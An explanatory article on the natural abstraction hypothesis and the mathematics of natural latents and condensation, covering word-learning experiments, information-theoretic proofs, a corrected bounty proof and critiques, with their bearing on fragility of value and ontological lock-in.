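# The natural abstraction hypothesis and what it implies for the fragility of value and ontological lock-in

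## The hypothesis, its terms and the two worries it bears on

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the physical world lends itself to certain summaries, that a wide range of minds will learn roughly the same ones, and that most everyday human concepts, such as "tree" or "dog", are among them. The standard statement comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want from them), who published *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* on the forum LessWrong on April 6, 2021. Wentworth pursued the idea because people care about trees, cars and other people, but nobody knows how to describe what they care about in terms of atoms. If machines learn human concepts anyway, much of that difficulty goes away.

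### Why three dogs are enough

A child hears an adult call a passing Dalmatian, Max, a "dog". *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) points out that the word could mean every dog, every animal, Max alone, anything with spots, the front half of a dog, or dogs together with the Lone Ranger's horse. The child has seen nothing that rules out any of these meanings.

Preschoolers can still infer what a new word covers from a few examples. In one of Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments, 36 children aged three and four were introduced to a puppet who used words from another language for its toys. Some children saw three varied members of an ordinary category, such as three different kinds of dog, each labeled "fep". They extended the word to other members of that category 75% of the time, but to things outside it in the same broad class, such as other animals, only 8% of the time.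 When the three examples were nearly identical, such as three terriers, the children mostly applied the word only to terriers.

Xu and Tenenbaum explain this with probability. If "fep" meant "animal", it would be an odd coincidence for three feps in a row to be dogs. If dogs make up a tenth of the animals a child might be shown, three dogs in a row are a thousand times more likely when the word means "dog" than when it means "animal". But this calculation needs a short list of candidate meanings. Xu and Tenenbaum got theirs by asking adults how similar the objects looked and grouping the answers into a tree of nested clusters, which left out odd candidates such as the one involving the Lone Ranger's horse. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, disputes the mechanism. In Caplan's model, the child builds a candidate category from noticed features and adjusts it as examples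 arrive, which would explain why people generalize differently when they see the examples one at a time instead of all together. In both accounts, the learner brings strong leanings about which things belong together.

Those leanings must eliminate almost all the rules a learner could otherwise consider. There are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures that can be stored in a million bits. A rule for spotting apples must answer yes or no for each, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. A learner with no leanings would need about 2^1,000,000 labeled pictures to find the right one. Wentworth did this calculation loosely for a one-megabyte image in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, and contrasted the result with babies, who need one or two apples.

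The word "babies" overstates the case. In *The Limits of Infants' Early Word Learning* (2019), ten-month-olds quickly learned which of two new words went with which object, but mostly failed to extend the words to new objects of the same kind. The preschoolers in the puppet experiment had years of experience, and most of the toys were of familiar kinds, so they were quickly attaching a word to a concept they probably already had. This leaves the question of why they all had the concept "dog" and none had "dogs plus one horse". Part of the answer may lie in the human brain, since children tend to apply words to whole objects and to objects of similar shape, but Wentworth holds that much of the answer lies in the world.

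### World models, latent variables and bits

A world model is the internal structure a system uses to predict its environment. The model's ontology is the set of concepts, or variables, the model uses to represent the environment. Air pressure, for example, is in a weather forecaster's ontology but not in a toddler's. (Philosophers also use "ontology" for the study of what exists.) An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps only some of the information about it. A latent variable is an unobserved variable that explains how the observed variables are related.

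The rest of the discussion uses a pair of coins as its example. They look alike, but one lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone picks one at random, hides which it is, and tosses it repeatedly. You see only the tosses, but the coin's identity, a latent variable, explains why they tend to agree. The number of heads is an abstraction. Recording a hundred tosses without compression takes a hundred bits, while the count takes fewer than seven. The count is still as good as the full record for guessing the coin or the next toss, because the order of the tosses doesn't help with either guess.

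The measures of information used in this field descend from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, whose concern was how to reproduce a message at the far end of a noisy channel. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a two-headed coin 0, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time about 0.47. In the game above, the first toss has an entropy of 1 bit, because you don't know which coin you are watching and heads and tails are equally likely overall.

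Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty left in X once you know Y. If X is the first toss and Y is the identity of the coin, H(X|Y) is 0.47 bits. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), measures how much knowing one variable helps predict the other. In this example, it is 0.53 bits.

If the first toss is heads, the second is heads with probability 82%, so the two tosses share about 0.32 bits of information. Once you know which coin it is, they share none. This property, called mediation, is half of the definition of a natural latent, the mathematical object that Wentworth and a collaborator, David Lorell, later used in place of the looser word "abstraction".

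The last quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how badly a model Q does when the truth is P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)).

Mistaking the 90% coin for a fair one adds an average of 0.53 bits of surprise per toss. Mistaking a fair coin for the 90% coin adds 0.74, so the order of P and Q matters. The divergence is zero only when the two are identical, which makes it convenient for measuring how far a condition is from holding exactly. Mutual information is itself a KL divergence. The 0.32 bits that two tosses share are the extra surprise, on average, from treating the tosses as independent.

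### From trees in neural networks to a general claim

Wentworth used the idea before he stated it in full. *Alignment By Default* (August 2020) starts from the observation that many neural networks trained only to predict their data have a single neuron, or a simple direction in the network's activity, that responds to trees. This is odd because a simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict everything about the trees, yet nothing in it would correspond simply to "tree". Wentworth's explanation was that real systems can't track every molecule, so they need summaries. "Tree" is a good summary because it keeps the information that matters for predicting distant things and drops the details that noise would wipe out before they got that far.

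*Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) extends this to most physical systems, claiming that the information relevant "far away" has far fewer dimensions than the system itself. A gear is made of a vast number of jostling atoms, but you need only one number, its angle of rotation, to predict the rest of the gearbox. When balls bounce in a sealed box, chaos magnifies even slight uncertainty about their positions and speeds until you can predict only what the motion conserves: the energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. The ideal gas law is based on this summary.

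Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims: the world abstracts well ("abstractability"), a wide variety of minds learn approximately the same abstractions ("convergence"), and people use those abstractions in everyday thought and language ("human-compatibility"). He regards the first and third claims as empirical and hopes for theorems on convergence.

Some of the claims can hold while others fail. Take the air in a bedroom. You can predict how the heating will behave from the temperature and perhaps a few other numbers, without tracking the roughly 10^27 molecules, so abstractability holds. Convergence could still fail if a computer with an enormous memory tracked each molecule and never formed the concept of temperature, while a smaller machine relied on it. Even if every machine and every alien settled on temperature, human-compatibility could fail, because the older human concept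 is how cold a thing feels, which depends on having skin. A metal door handle feels colder than the wooden door at the same temperature because metal draws heat out of the hand faster.

Animals offer a real test of convergence, but the evidence so far is slight. In *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*, van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012) taught Gable, a border collie who reliably knew 43 toys by name, that a furry blue piece of foam was a "dax". Children and adults extend such a word to things of the same shape. Gable went by size at first, picking the dax-sized object over a larger one ten times out of ten, and after 39 days of familiarity with the word he tended to go by texture. This was one dog, and the experimenters had cut the foam so that shape, size and texture varied separately, which leaves a learner little to go on except its own bias. Toys with a real use may be a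 fairer test. Science News' *Tug or fetch?* described research in September 2025 in which some dogs with large vocabularies sorted new toys by how people had played with them, with no physical feature to help, which is much closer to how people group tools.

### How much sameness the hypothesis needs

"Minds learn the same abstractions" can mean several different things. The weakest claim is that nearly all minds draw on the same fairly small set of summaries, though each may use a different part of it. For example, one mind might track a gear's speed and another its temperature, but none would track the jitter of a particular atom.

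A bolder claim is that the stock of abstractions is roughly discrete. It includes speed and temperature but not an arbitrary blend such as speed squared times temperature, even though a mind could compute it. Much of the hypothesis's practical value depends on this claim, because if concepts shaded into one another without gaps, countless concepts would be almost the same as "dog", and a few examples could never single out the right one.

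Another claim is that general-purpose minds can all learn any natural abstraction. Someone raised on a tropical island has no concept of snow but will pick it up on the first snowy morning. If the claim is true, people could learn a natural abstraction that a machine has and they lack, provided it fits in a human head. Whether people and present-day AI systems both belong to this class of minds is a separate question, and nobody has defined the class exactly. The hypothesis could also be true even if a particular mathematical account of these abstractions is wrong.

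A different ambiguity matters more for alignment. The hypothesis could mean that there is one set of abstractions for a given part of the world, or only that the number of usable sets is limited. Wentworth's examples mostly support the weaker reading. For instance, billions of things might affect a sled's speed on a slope, but controlling about a dozen is enough to get a consistent result. This shows that a short list of variables works, but not that it is the only one that would.

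Human navigation suggests that more than one set of concepts can suit the same task. Traditional navigators in the Pacific followed a voyage by picturing a third island, off to the side, and tracking its position against the stars as they sailed. Western anthropologists, used to seeing a route from above on a chart, had great trouble understanding this, and some thought the third island was an emergency refuge. Both systems get a boat to its destination. Cases like this are evidence against a unique set of concepts, at least for skills that depend on tools and training, but it remains quite plausible that the number of sets is limited. A designer then could not assume, as a unique set would allow, that a capable machine's concepts matched human ones. The designer would have to find out which set the machine uses and then translate, which is harder but may well be feasible.

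Few people work on these questions under this name. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a directory of AI safety research, estimates that there are between one and ten full-time researchers. Much of the relevant evidence comes from machine learning and psychology researchers who were studying other questions.

### Two worries

One alignment worry the hypothesis bears on is the fragility of value, the claim that small errors in a value system lead to outcomes of little value when something optimizes hard for it. For example, a description of a good life might be right in almost every respect but leave out the company of other people. A weak system following it might do little harm, but a powerful one would give up company whenever doing so gained slightly more of anything in the description. The hypothesis bears on how likely such errors are, and on whether a rough description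 of a concept is enough to pick out the concept people meant. It does not by itself imply that human values are a natural abstraction, because people may care about things that are natural abstractions, such as trees and each other, in ways that are peculiar to people. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gave perhaps a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

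The other worry is ontological lock-in. The phrase has no settled meaning in the alignment literature. Here it means that a system's goals, or a society's thinking, become tied to one set of concepts in a way that is hard to revise later. Around 1800 many chemists believed that heat was a fluid, which they called caloric. A machine built then to conserve caloric would have faced what alignment researchers call an ontological crisis once its world model improved, because its goal would refer to something the new model did not contain. Lock-in would mean that the machine kept acting on the old concept anyway, or that its owners could no longer rewrite the goal. This differs from ontology mismatch, the lack of a faithful translation between one mind's concepts and another's, because the machine and its builders would have shared the concept of caloric.

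## When two minds must share a concept: the mathematics of natural latents

Suppose Alice and Bob both watch the game with the 90% coin and the 10% coin. Alice explains the tosses by a hidden coin. Bob has no such idea. He keeps a tally, d, of heads so far minus tails so far, and has a rule that the next toss will be heads with probability

(0.9 × 9^d + 0.1) / (9^d + 1).

After a single head, d is 1 and Bob's rule gives 82%, the same as Alice's. The two agree after every possible sequence of tosses, so no number of tosses could show that either is wrong, even though Alice's world model contains a coin and Bob's contains only a tally.

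Two models can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different insides. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from this problem, which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. If this were usual, shared experience would never guarantee shared concepts. But people manage to talk to each other, so something must usually prevent such differences. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know what would guarantee a translation between two minds, rather than just make one likely.

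### What survives at a distance

Wentworth's earlier work on the question was about which information travels, and its main example is a gas. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, arrived at the same hope independently and has given a clear version of the example. The task is to predict the velocity of one particular molecule in a sealed box a long time from now. You could get the right answer by simulating the whole box if you had exact knowledge of every molecule and enough computing power. Otherwise, chaos ruins the simulation, and the best you can do is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, a standard spread of likely velocities that you can write down knowing only the average energy per molecule.

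Extra intelligence doesn't improve on the prediction from energy until there is enough of it for a perfect simulation, which takes far more. There is no "double-energy", as Soares puts it, for a better physicist to discover. Even a superintelligence would therefore need the concept of energy or something equivalent to it.

In 2021 Wentworth extended this to anything that passes from place to place in steps. He called the result the Telephone Theorem, after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Physical influences are local, so heat from a toaster has to pass through every layer of air between the toaster and a thermometer. Each layer is like one player in the game.

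The original message is M₀, and the later versions are M₁, M₂ and so on, each depending only on the one before. The mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ) can't rise along the line, because no player can restore what an earlier player lost. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Wentworth showed that the information left at that point is carried by a deterministic constraint. Some feature of each message, fₙ(Mₙ), equals the corresponding feature of the next message with a probability that approaches 1, and this feature contains everything the message still reveals about M₀. One such feature is always the set of probabilities a listener would give to each possible M₀ after hearing Mₙ.

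So information either passes almost perfectly at almost every step or disappears. If each player relays a yes-or-no answer correctly 99% of the time, the first listener has 0.92 bits of information about the original answer and the hundredth has 0.013.

Making many copies can make up for the noise in each one. Suppose you cut two pieces of string to match the length of an original, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with a small random error in every cut. The average length in the tenth generation, which has 1,024 pieces, is very close to the average in the eleventh, and the averages of successive generations get closer as you continue. The average survives the copying, and however many generations you make, it remains about as good a guide to the original length as a single cut would be.

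The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because any uncertainty that can only rise and has a ceiling must level off. The hypothesis also needs the surviving information to fit in a small summary, which the proof doesn't show. Wentworth had described that claim as more or less proven and later conceded that he had been overexcited. The theorem also covers only the limit of infinite distance, where hardly anything people care about survives. For example, the speed of a gear matters to a mechanic standing next to it but not to anyone very far away. A theory of everyday concepts has to work at ordinary distances and with a finite amount of evidence.

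### Two conditions on a latent variable

The definition of natural latents does not use distance. In Wentworth and Lorell's setup, Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, which could be two regions of a gas or two batches of coin tosses. They agree on the probability of every combination of values, a condition called agreement on observables, but may disagree about everything else. Alice's model also contains a latent variable A, and Bob's a latent variable B.

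Both latents must satisfy mediation, which means that once you know the latent, X₁ gives you no further information about X₂, so each agent can fully explain why the two observables are related. The mediation error of A is I(X₁;X₂|A), the information the observables still share once you know A. It is zero when mediation holds exactly.

Alice would like a guarantee that A is a function of B, whatever latent Bob uses. Then anyone who could read Bob's latent could work out hers. To get the guarantee, her latent must also satisfy redundancy, meaning that you can work it out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a photograph of a bicycle, where you can tell the bicycle's color from almost any small patch of the frame. The redundancy errors are H(A|X₁) and H(A|X₂), the uncertainty about A that remains after you have seen one observable. A latent that satisfies both mediation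 and redundancy is a natural latent.

The conditions constrain a latent in opposite directions, as two copies of the same novel show. One copy has coffee stains and the other has notes in the margins. Let X₁ be everything about the first copy and X₂ everything about the second. The text is a natural latent because you can read it in either copy and, once you know it, knowing about the stains in one doesn't help you predict the notes in the other.

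Many other latents satisfy only one of the conditions. The text plus today's weather satisfies mediation, and so does a complete description of the first copy, including its stains. Neither satisfies redundancy, because you can't learn today's weather from either copy, or the first copy's stains from the second. The first chapter and the number of pages both satisfy redundancy, but they fail mediation because they don't explain why the last chapters match. Mediation requires a latent to include everything the two copies share, and redundancy requires it to include nothing else, so only the text satisfies both, up to a change of notation.

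For a gas in a fixed container, temperature very nearly satisfies both conditions. A cubic millimeter of ordinary air contains about 2.5 × 10^16 molecules, enough in principle to estimate the temperature to within a few billionths of its value, so any two such regions yield practically the same estimate. Because the molecules move chaotically, once you know the temperature, the positions and velocities of those in one region give you almost no information about those in a region some distance away.

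### Why a mediator determines everything redundant

The central theorem is that any latent M that satisfies mediation over X₁ and X₂ determines any latent R that satisfies redundancy over them, even if M and R are quite different. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a 2024 post, compares M to a pipe between X₁ and X₂. If the pipe is the only connection and the same information turns up at both ends, it must have gone through the pipe.

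When both conditions hold exactly, the proof takes only a few lines. You can compute R from X₁ or from X₂ and get the same answer. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so the two answers are also independent given M. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they are constant, so each value of M allows only one value of R.

The real world rarely satisfies either condition exactly, so it matters that the result degrades gracefully. With errors, the theorem becomes

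H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂).

The left side is how unsure you are about R once you know M. The right side is the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors.

To see why this holds, suppose you know M and then look at X₁. Your remaining uncertainty about R is at most H(R|X₁). The uncertainty removed is the information X₁ gives about R, which is at most the information it gives about R and X₂ together. That total has two parts. The first is the information X₁ gives about X₂, which is the mediation error. The second is the information X₁ would add about R if you already knew X₂, which is at most H(R|X₂), because no more uncertainty than that would remain.

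A natural latent satisfies redundancy, so every latent that mediates between the same observables determines it. This makes it the smallest mediator ("minimality"). It also satisfies mediation, so it determines every redundant latent, which makes it the largest of those ("maximality"). Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other ("uniqueness"). They carry the same information under different labels, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

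Alice now has her guarantee. Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so if hers is natural, his determines it.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent can provide this guarantee. Bob may use any latent that mediates, and X₁ itself does, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could use X₂ instead, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, and a latent that is a function of each variable is redundant by definition.

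Despite the converse, a concept that isn't a natural latent may still translate perfectly well between the minds that actually exist, though this isn't guaranteed. That's because a Bob who uses X₁ as his latent has memorized half the data without explaining anything, and real minds can't memorize much of their data this way.

The guarantee also applies in only one direction. Bob's latent may contain a lot of information that Alice's doesn't, and nothing ensures that she can reconstruct that information unless his latent is also natural. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system, the AI's concept may have no human equivalent, even though the human concept can be recovered from it.

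The theorem does apply to the Bob who keeps a tally. Suppose he and Alice watch two batches of eleven tosses, all with the same coin. Bob carries over only his tally from the first batch, and the tally mediates between the batches because the order of the earlier tosses doesn't help him predict the later ones. Alice's hidden coin is nearly redundant because eleven tosses leave an average of only 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is. By the inequality, Bob's tally determines Alice's coin to within about 0.003 bits. Bob has never thought about coins, but anyone who knew his tally could tell Alice whether it was the 90% coin, which gives a high tally, or the other, which gives a low one.

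None of this shows that minds will form natural latents, and Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuition for why they might. A system that predicts one thing from another through a narrow channel has reason to keep the smallest mediator, because the channel has little capacity. If any one input could be lost or corrupted, a system also has reason to track information that several inputs share.

### How much evidence a natural latent needs

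Natural latents don't always exist. If Alice and Bob see one toss before the break and one after, the identity of the coin still mediates perfectly, but a single toss leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, so redundancy fails badly. With the same coins but five tosses in each batch, the uncertainty falls to 0.043 bits, because each observable covers more of the world.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities will nearly always match, unless the coin is close to fair.

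Here the bias is the mediator, because the flips are independent once you know it. The majority in the first batch is the redundant latent. Carol can read it off the first batch exactly, and she can guess it from the second batch with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. This uncertainty is small because a thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so Carol has real doubt about the majority only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The chance of that is about 6%, and in those cases she is missing about one bit, which gives a rough average of 0.06 bits.

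Wentworth and Lorell allow an error of 0.058 bits for each of the two redundancy conditions, so they get a bound of about 0.12 bits on the uncertainty about the majority that remains once you know the bias. They leave tightening this to 0.058 bits as an exercise for the reader. The inequality above gives the tighter bound directly, because the redundancy error for the first batch is zero. The true uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, not far below that bound.

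The majority isn't a natural latent, though, because it leaves out much of the information the two batches share. If all you know is that heads came up more often, the bias could still be anywhere from about one half to 1, and seeing 900 heads in one batch would lead you to expect about 900 in the other.

The bias rounded to a reasonable number of digits works as a natural latent, but the exact bias doesn't, because no batch of flips reveals more than the first couple of its infinitely many decimal places. The total number of heads in all 2,000 flips doesn't work either. If you know that the total is 1,204 and that the first batch had 611, then you know that the second had 593, so the batches are completely dependent on each other given the total. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post on the same theory, warns that most of the subtle mistakes people make with natural latents involve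 this kind of excess precision. Rounding the bias more coarsely improves redundancy but worsens mediation, and for a quantity that varies smoothly, no rounding makes both errors vanish.

A table of probabilities shows when both do vanish. It has a row for each value of X₁, a column for each value of X₂, and the probability of each combination in its cell. An exact natural latent exists when you can reorder the rows and columns so that all the nonzero cells fall into separate blocks, with the row and column independent of each other inside each block. The natural latent is the label of the block. With the two novels, each possible text has its own block, whose cells are all the ways readers might mark their copies.

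The blocks depend on the zeros in the rest of the table. If every combination of X₁ and X₂ is possible, there's only one block, and an exact natural latent exists only when the observables are independent, in which case it's a constant that carries no information about either. In practice, useful natural latents depend on some combinations being nearly impossible, such as two neighboring regions of still air having noticeably different temperatures.

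### Latents with noise in them

The first version of the theory had a looser redundancy condition. It required only that, once you had seen X₁, X₂ gave no further information about the latent. The latent didn't have to be a function of X₁. Wentworth and Lorell call latents that satisfy this version "stochastic" and those that satisfy the stricter version "deterministic".

A reader of their work gave the example of a mirror that fogs over and skin that gets goose pimples at about the same temperature. The temperature explains why the two happen together. Once you have looked at the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know what it is. So the temperature is a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one. The deterministic latent here is which side of the threshold the temperature is on.

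Attaching the result of an unrelated die roll to any natural latent produces a stochastic latent that still satisfies the looser conditions. Alice's latent might contain one die roll and Bob's another, and then neither is a function of the other. An earlier draft of the 2025 paper, also called *Natural Latents*, therefore claimed only that Alice's latent was a "stochastic function" of Bob's, meaning that Bob's contained all the information Alice's did about the observables, while hers might also contain noise of its own. The looser version also needed an additional assumption to rule out odd three-way interactions. The strict version has shorter proofs and better bounds.

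On the other hand, stochastic latents are easier to look for in data. You search for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to prove that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors at most a fixed number of times larger. They could then search for the stochastic kind and use the deterministic kind. In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof. In August they posted their own, in which the fixed number is 9, as *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists").

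The published proof was wrong. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had been planning to try for the bounty but studied the proof instead, and found the flaw after about 20 hours. One step approximated a KL divergence by the leading term of a series, which works only when the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities is close to 1 for every outcome. Wentworth and Lorell had tried to ensure this by scaling down the differences between the distributions, but their method scaled down most of the probabilities at the same rate, which left those ratios unchanged. With Lorell's help, Harwood and Gillen then built examples in which this step multiplied the error by an arbitrarily large factor. This doesn't affect the theorems about Alice and Bob, because the September 2025 paper assumes the strict form of redundancy from the start.

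The conjecture itself still looked true. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) searched by computer for cases where the best deterministic latent was much worse than the best stochastic one. For variables with two or three possible values, the worst ratio they found was about 1.82.

They also worked out the errors of two very simple deterministic latents. A constant satisfies redundancy perfectly, and its only error is the information that X₁ and X₂ share. A copy of X₁ mediates perfectly, and its only error is H(X₁|X₂). Both can always be constructed, so the best deterministic latent is never worse than the better of the two. This didn't settle the question, because nobody had a matching lower bound on the errors of stochastic latents. In some cases, both simple latents also have large errors. With the two novels, a constant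 leaves out the whole text and a copy of one volume includes all its stains, while the text itself has no error.

Harwood and Gillen guessed that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two. About seven months later, on August 11, 2026, Lorell published a proof after roughly a month of work with large language models. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has total errors at most 1,771 times those of the best stochastic latent. It also proves a formal statement of the conjecture that someone else had written independently beforehand, so the language models are unlikely to have proved something subtly different from what Lorell meant.

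Others quickly lowered the constant, first to 698 and then to 96. A proof that it must be at least 1.948 replaced Lorell's estimate of 1.838 from numerical tests. Another Lean proof gives a bound for any number of observables, though the bound weakens as the number grows.

The size of the constant matters in practice. Suppose two observables share 1 bit of information and the best stochastic latent has a total error of 0.02 bits. If the true constant is near 2, there's a deterministic latent with a small error, about 0.04 bits. With a constant of 96, the theorem guarantees only an error below 1.92 bits, and even a latent that never varies, and so explains nothing, does better. So for now the theorem is informative only when the stochastic latent's error is less than about a hundredth of the shared information. Lorell declined to write the proof out in prose because it was so ugly. He and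 others expect a proof with a constant near the true one to explain much more about why the result holds.

This result can't be strengthened to guarantee a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and has only moderately larger redundancy errors. For example, let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ an unreliable report of it. Suppose a stochastic latent reveals X₁ with probability 1/100 and is otherwise blank. It mediates slightly better than a constant and has a hundredth of the redundancy error of a full copy of X₁. A deterministic latent can't randomize in this way. To mediate even slightly better than a constant, it must have at least the redundancy error of the full copy, which is a hundred times that of the stochastic latent. Lowering the probability of revealing X₁ makes this ratio as large as you like.

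### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem about Alice and Bob tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that they make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Minds of very different ability often won't. A chess grandmaster and a beginner looking at the same position expect different moves, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the beginner's concepts are functions of the grandmaster's. However, the two minds need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. This is why Wentworth and Lorell hope that natural latents could identify the scientific concepts that will survive a change of theory, wherever the old theory's predictions were right.

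Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂, and the choice of division can determine whether a nontrivial natural latent exists. For example, two particles on a line might always be on the same side of the origin. If the observables are the particles' positions, you can determine the side from either one, so the side is redundant. But you could equally well describe the pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles. Those two numbers can be completely independent, in which case the only natural latent over them is trivial.

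Wentworth answers this objection by arguing that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world. No creature's senses deliver scrambled mixtures of signals from five distant places. That seems right for eyes and ears, but a center of mass is a sensible quantity that mixes distant things, and nobody has yet stated a rule that allows the good divisions and excludes the bad ones. Even when the division is uncontroversial, the grouping matters. The error bound for a thousand rolls of a loaded die is poor if each roll is treated as a separate observable, and much better if the rolls are treated as two batches of 500.

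Even if Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, computing it may be impractical. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. If Bob stored Alice's concept scrambled by such a function, H(A|B) would be zero, but she still couldn't read it. This extreme case is unlikely to arise by accident, since minds have no obvious reason to encrypt their concepts. But H(A|B) is the same whether the translation takes a second or longer than the age of the universe, and people who want to read a machine's concepts need to know which they face. They also need to find out which of the machine's internal variables are natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

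The largest assumption is that a natural latent exists at all. It's easy to show for coins, dice and gases. For trees or windows, nobody has written down the observables and measured the errors. Everyday concepts also come in overlapping hierarchies, which one latent over two observables can't represent. (A related theory called condensation, the subject of Harwood (2026), in *Condensation*, deals with whole collections of latents.)

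Soares wrote the sharpest criticism of this research in 2023, before natural latents, and it centered on the question of existence. He shared the hope behind the research and thought Wentworth had good intuitions. But after questioning Wentworth about the math during a journey of about 36 hours, he thought the technical results were "oversold and underwhelming". In his view, Wentworth would make a striking claim in English and cite a theorem for it, but the theorem was merely suggestive on inspection.

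One of his examples was a theorem about the information that survives when you repeatedly redraw each variable at random, given all the others. It held only for infinitely many variables, and Soares found a case in which the infinite answer wasn't the limit of the finite ones. Since there are only finitely many windows in the world, he didn't see how the theorem could explain the concept "window". Another example was a theorem that assumed a small summary of the data exists and concluded that the data had a mathematically convenient form. Soares objected that the existence of small summaries was what needed explaining.

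Wentworth accepted much of this. He agreed with Soares that the theorems didn't explain why small summaries exist, and called this a great big gap. When other critics raised the point about infinity around the same time, he told them that finite systems were the right target and had become a major focus of his work. He defended his informal style, arguing that making an idea rigorous before finding the right form for it wastes effort.

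The later mathematics resolves the complaint about infinity, because natural latents work for two finite observables, with errors measured in bits. *Natural Latents: The Math* describes the handling of approximation as a major piece that had been missing. The complaint about summaries remains, because the theorem starts from a natural latent and doesn't explain why the world should contain many of them. Soares guessed that any definition loose enough to include windows would admit an enormous number of natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would heavily influence which ones it used. The theorem allows for this, since two minds that attend to different parts of the world, or divide it differently, can each use natural latents and share few of them.

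## Learning a whole hierarchy of concepts from data

A natural latent is a single variable, but a world model needs many variables at many levels. Someone looking down a street has concepts for the weather, the row of houses, one particular house and its door, and each applies to a different part of the scene. Condensation, a theory Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, provides a way to score how well a collection of concepts organizes the data. It also gives conditions under which two good collections must match.

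### What it costs to answer a question

Abram Demski (2025), in a review of Eisenstat's paper, compares the problem to running an information desk. Clerks answer questions from a shelf of notebooks, each labeled with the questions it helps answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook labeled with any of them. The aim is to keep the pile small. If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both explain differential equations, a visitor who asks about both subjects gets the explanation twice. It's better to move the explanation into its own notebook, labeled with the questions about both subjects.

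In the theory, the observables X₁, …, Xₙ take the place of the questions, and every nonempty set A of observables can have its own latent, Y_A. Three observables allow seven latents, though most are usually empty. You must be able to rebuild each observable from the latents whose sets include it. To answer a question about a set B of observables, you read every latent whose set overlaps B. The cost is the conditioned score:

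score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | the latents above Y_A).

The sum covers every A that overlaps B, and a latent is above Y_A if its set contains all of A and more. The entropies are conditional because the clerk already has the more general notebooks on the desk. The score can't fall below H(X_B), the entropy of the observables in the question, because the latents must contain enough information to rebuild those observables. A condensation is perfect if its score equals this lower bound for every possible question.

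*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then equally likely to be either of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". If you store each word separately, at 2 bits each, answering a question about the first two means reading 4 bits. Their joint entropy is only 3 bits, and the extra bit comes from reading the topic twice. If you instead store the topic once, in the latent for all three words, each word needs only one more bit, and answering any question takes exactly as many bits as the entropy of the words it covers. If you store the topic in the latent for only the second and third words, the first word needs its own copy, and any question about the first word and at least one of the others takes one bit too many.

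### Thirty-six points in four clusters

In *A summary of condensation*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) work through a richer case with 36 points on a plane. The points always form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A simplified version with round numbers shows how the scoring works. Suppose each point has a 12-bit address, in which six bits locate its group, four locate its cluster within the group and two locate the point within the cluster. You know in advance which points belong together, but not where they are. Together, the 36 points then contain 2 × 6 + 4 × 4 + 36 × 2 = 100 bits. The table gives the number of bits needed to answer each of four questions, if points 35 and 36 are in the same cluster.

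| How the model stores the points | Point 1 | Point 36 | Points 35 and 36 | All 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 12 | 12 | 14 | 100 |
| Each point separately | 12 | 12 | 24 | 432 |
| Each point given all earlier ones | 12 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One block for everything | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Groups, clusters, then points | 12 | 12 | 14 | 100 |

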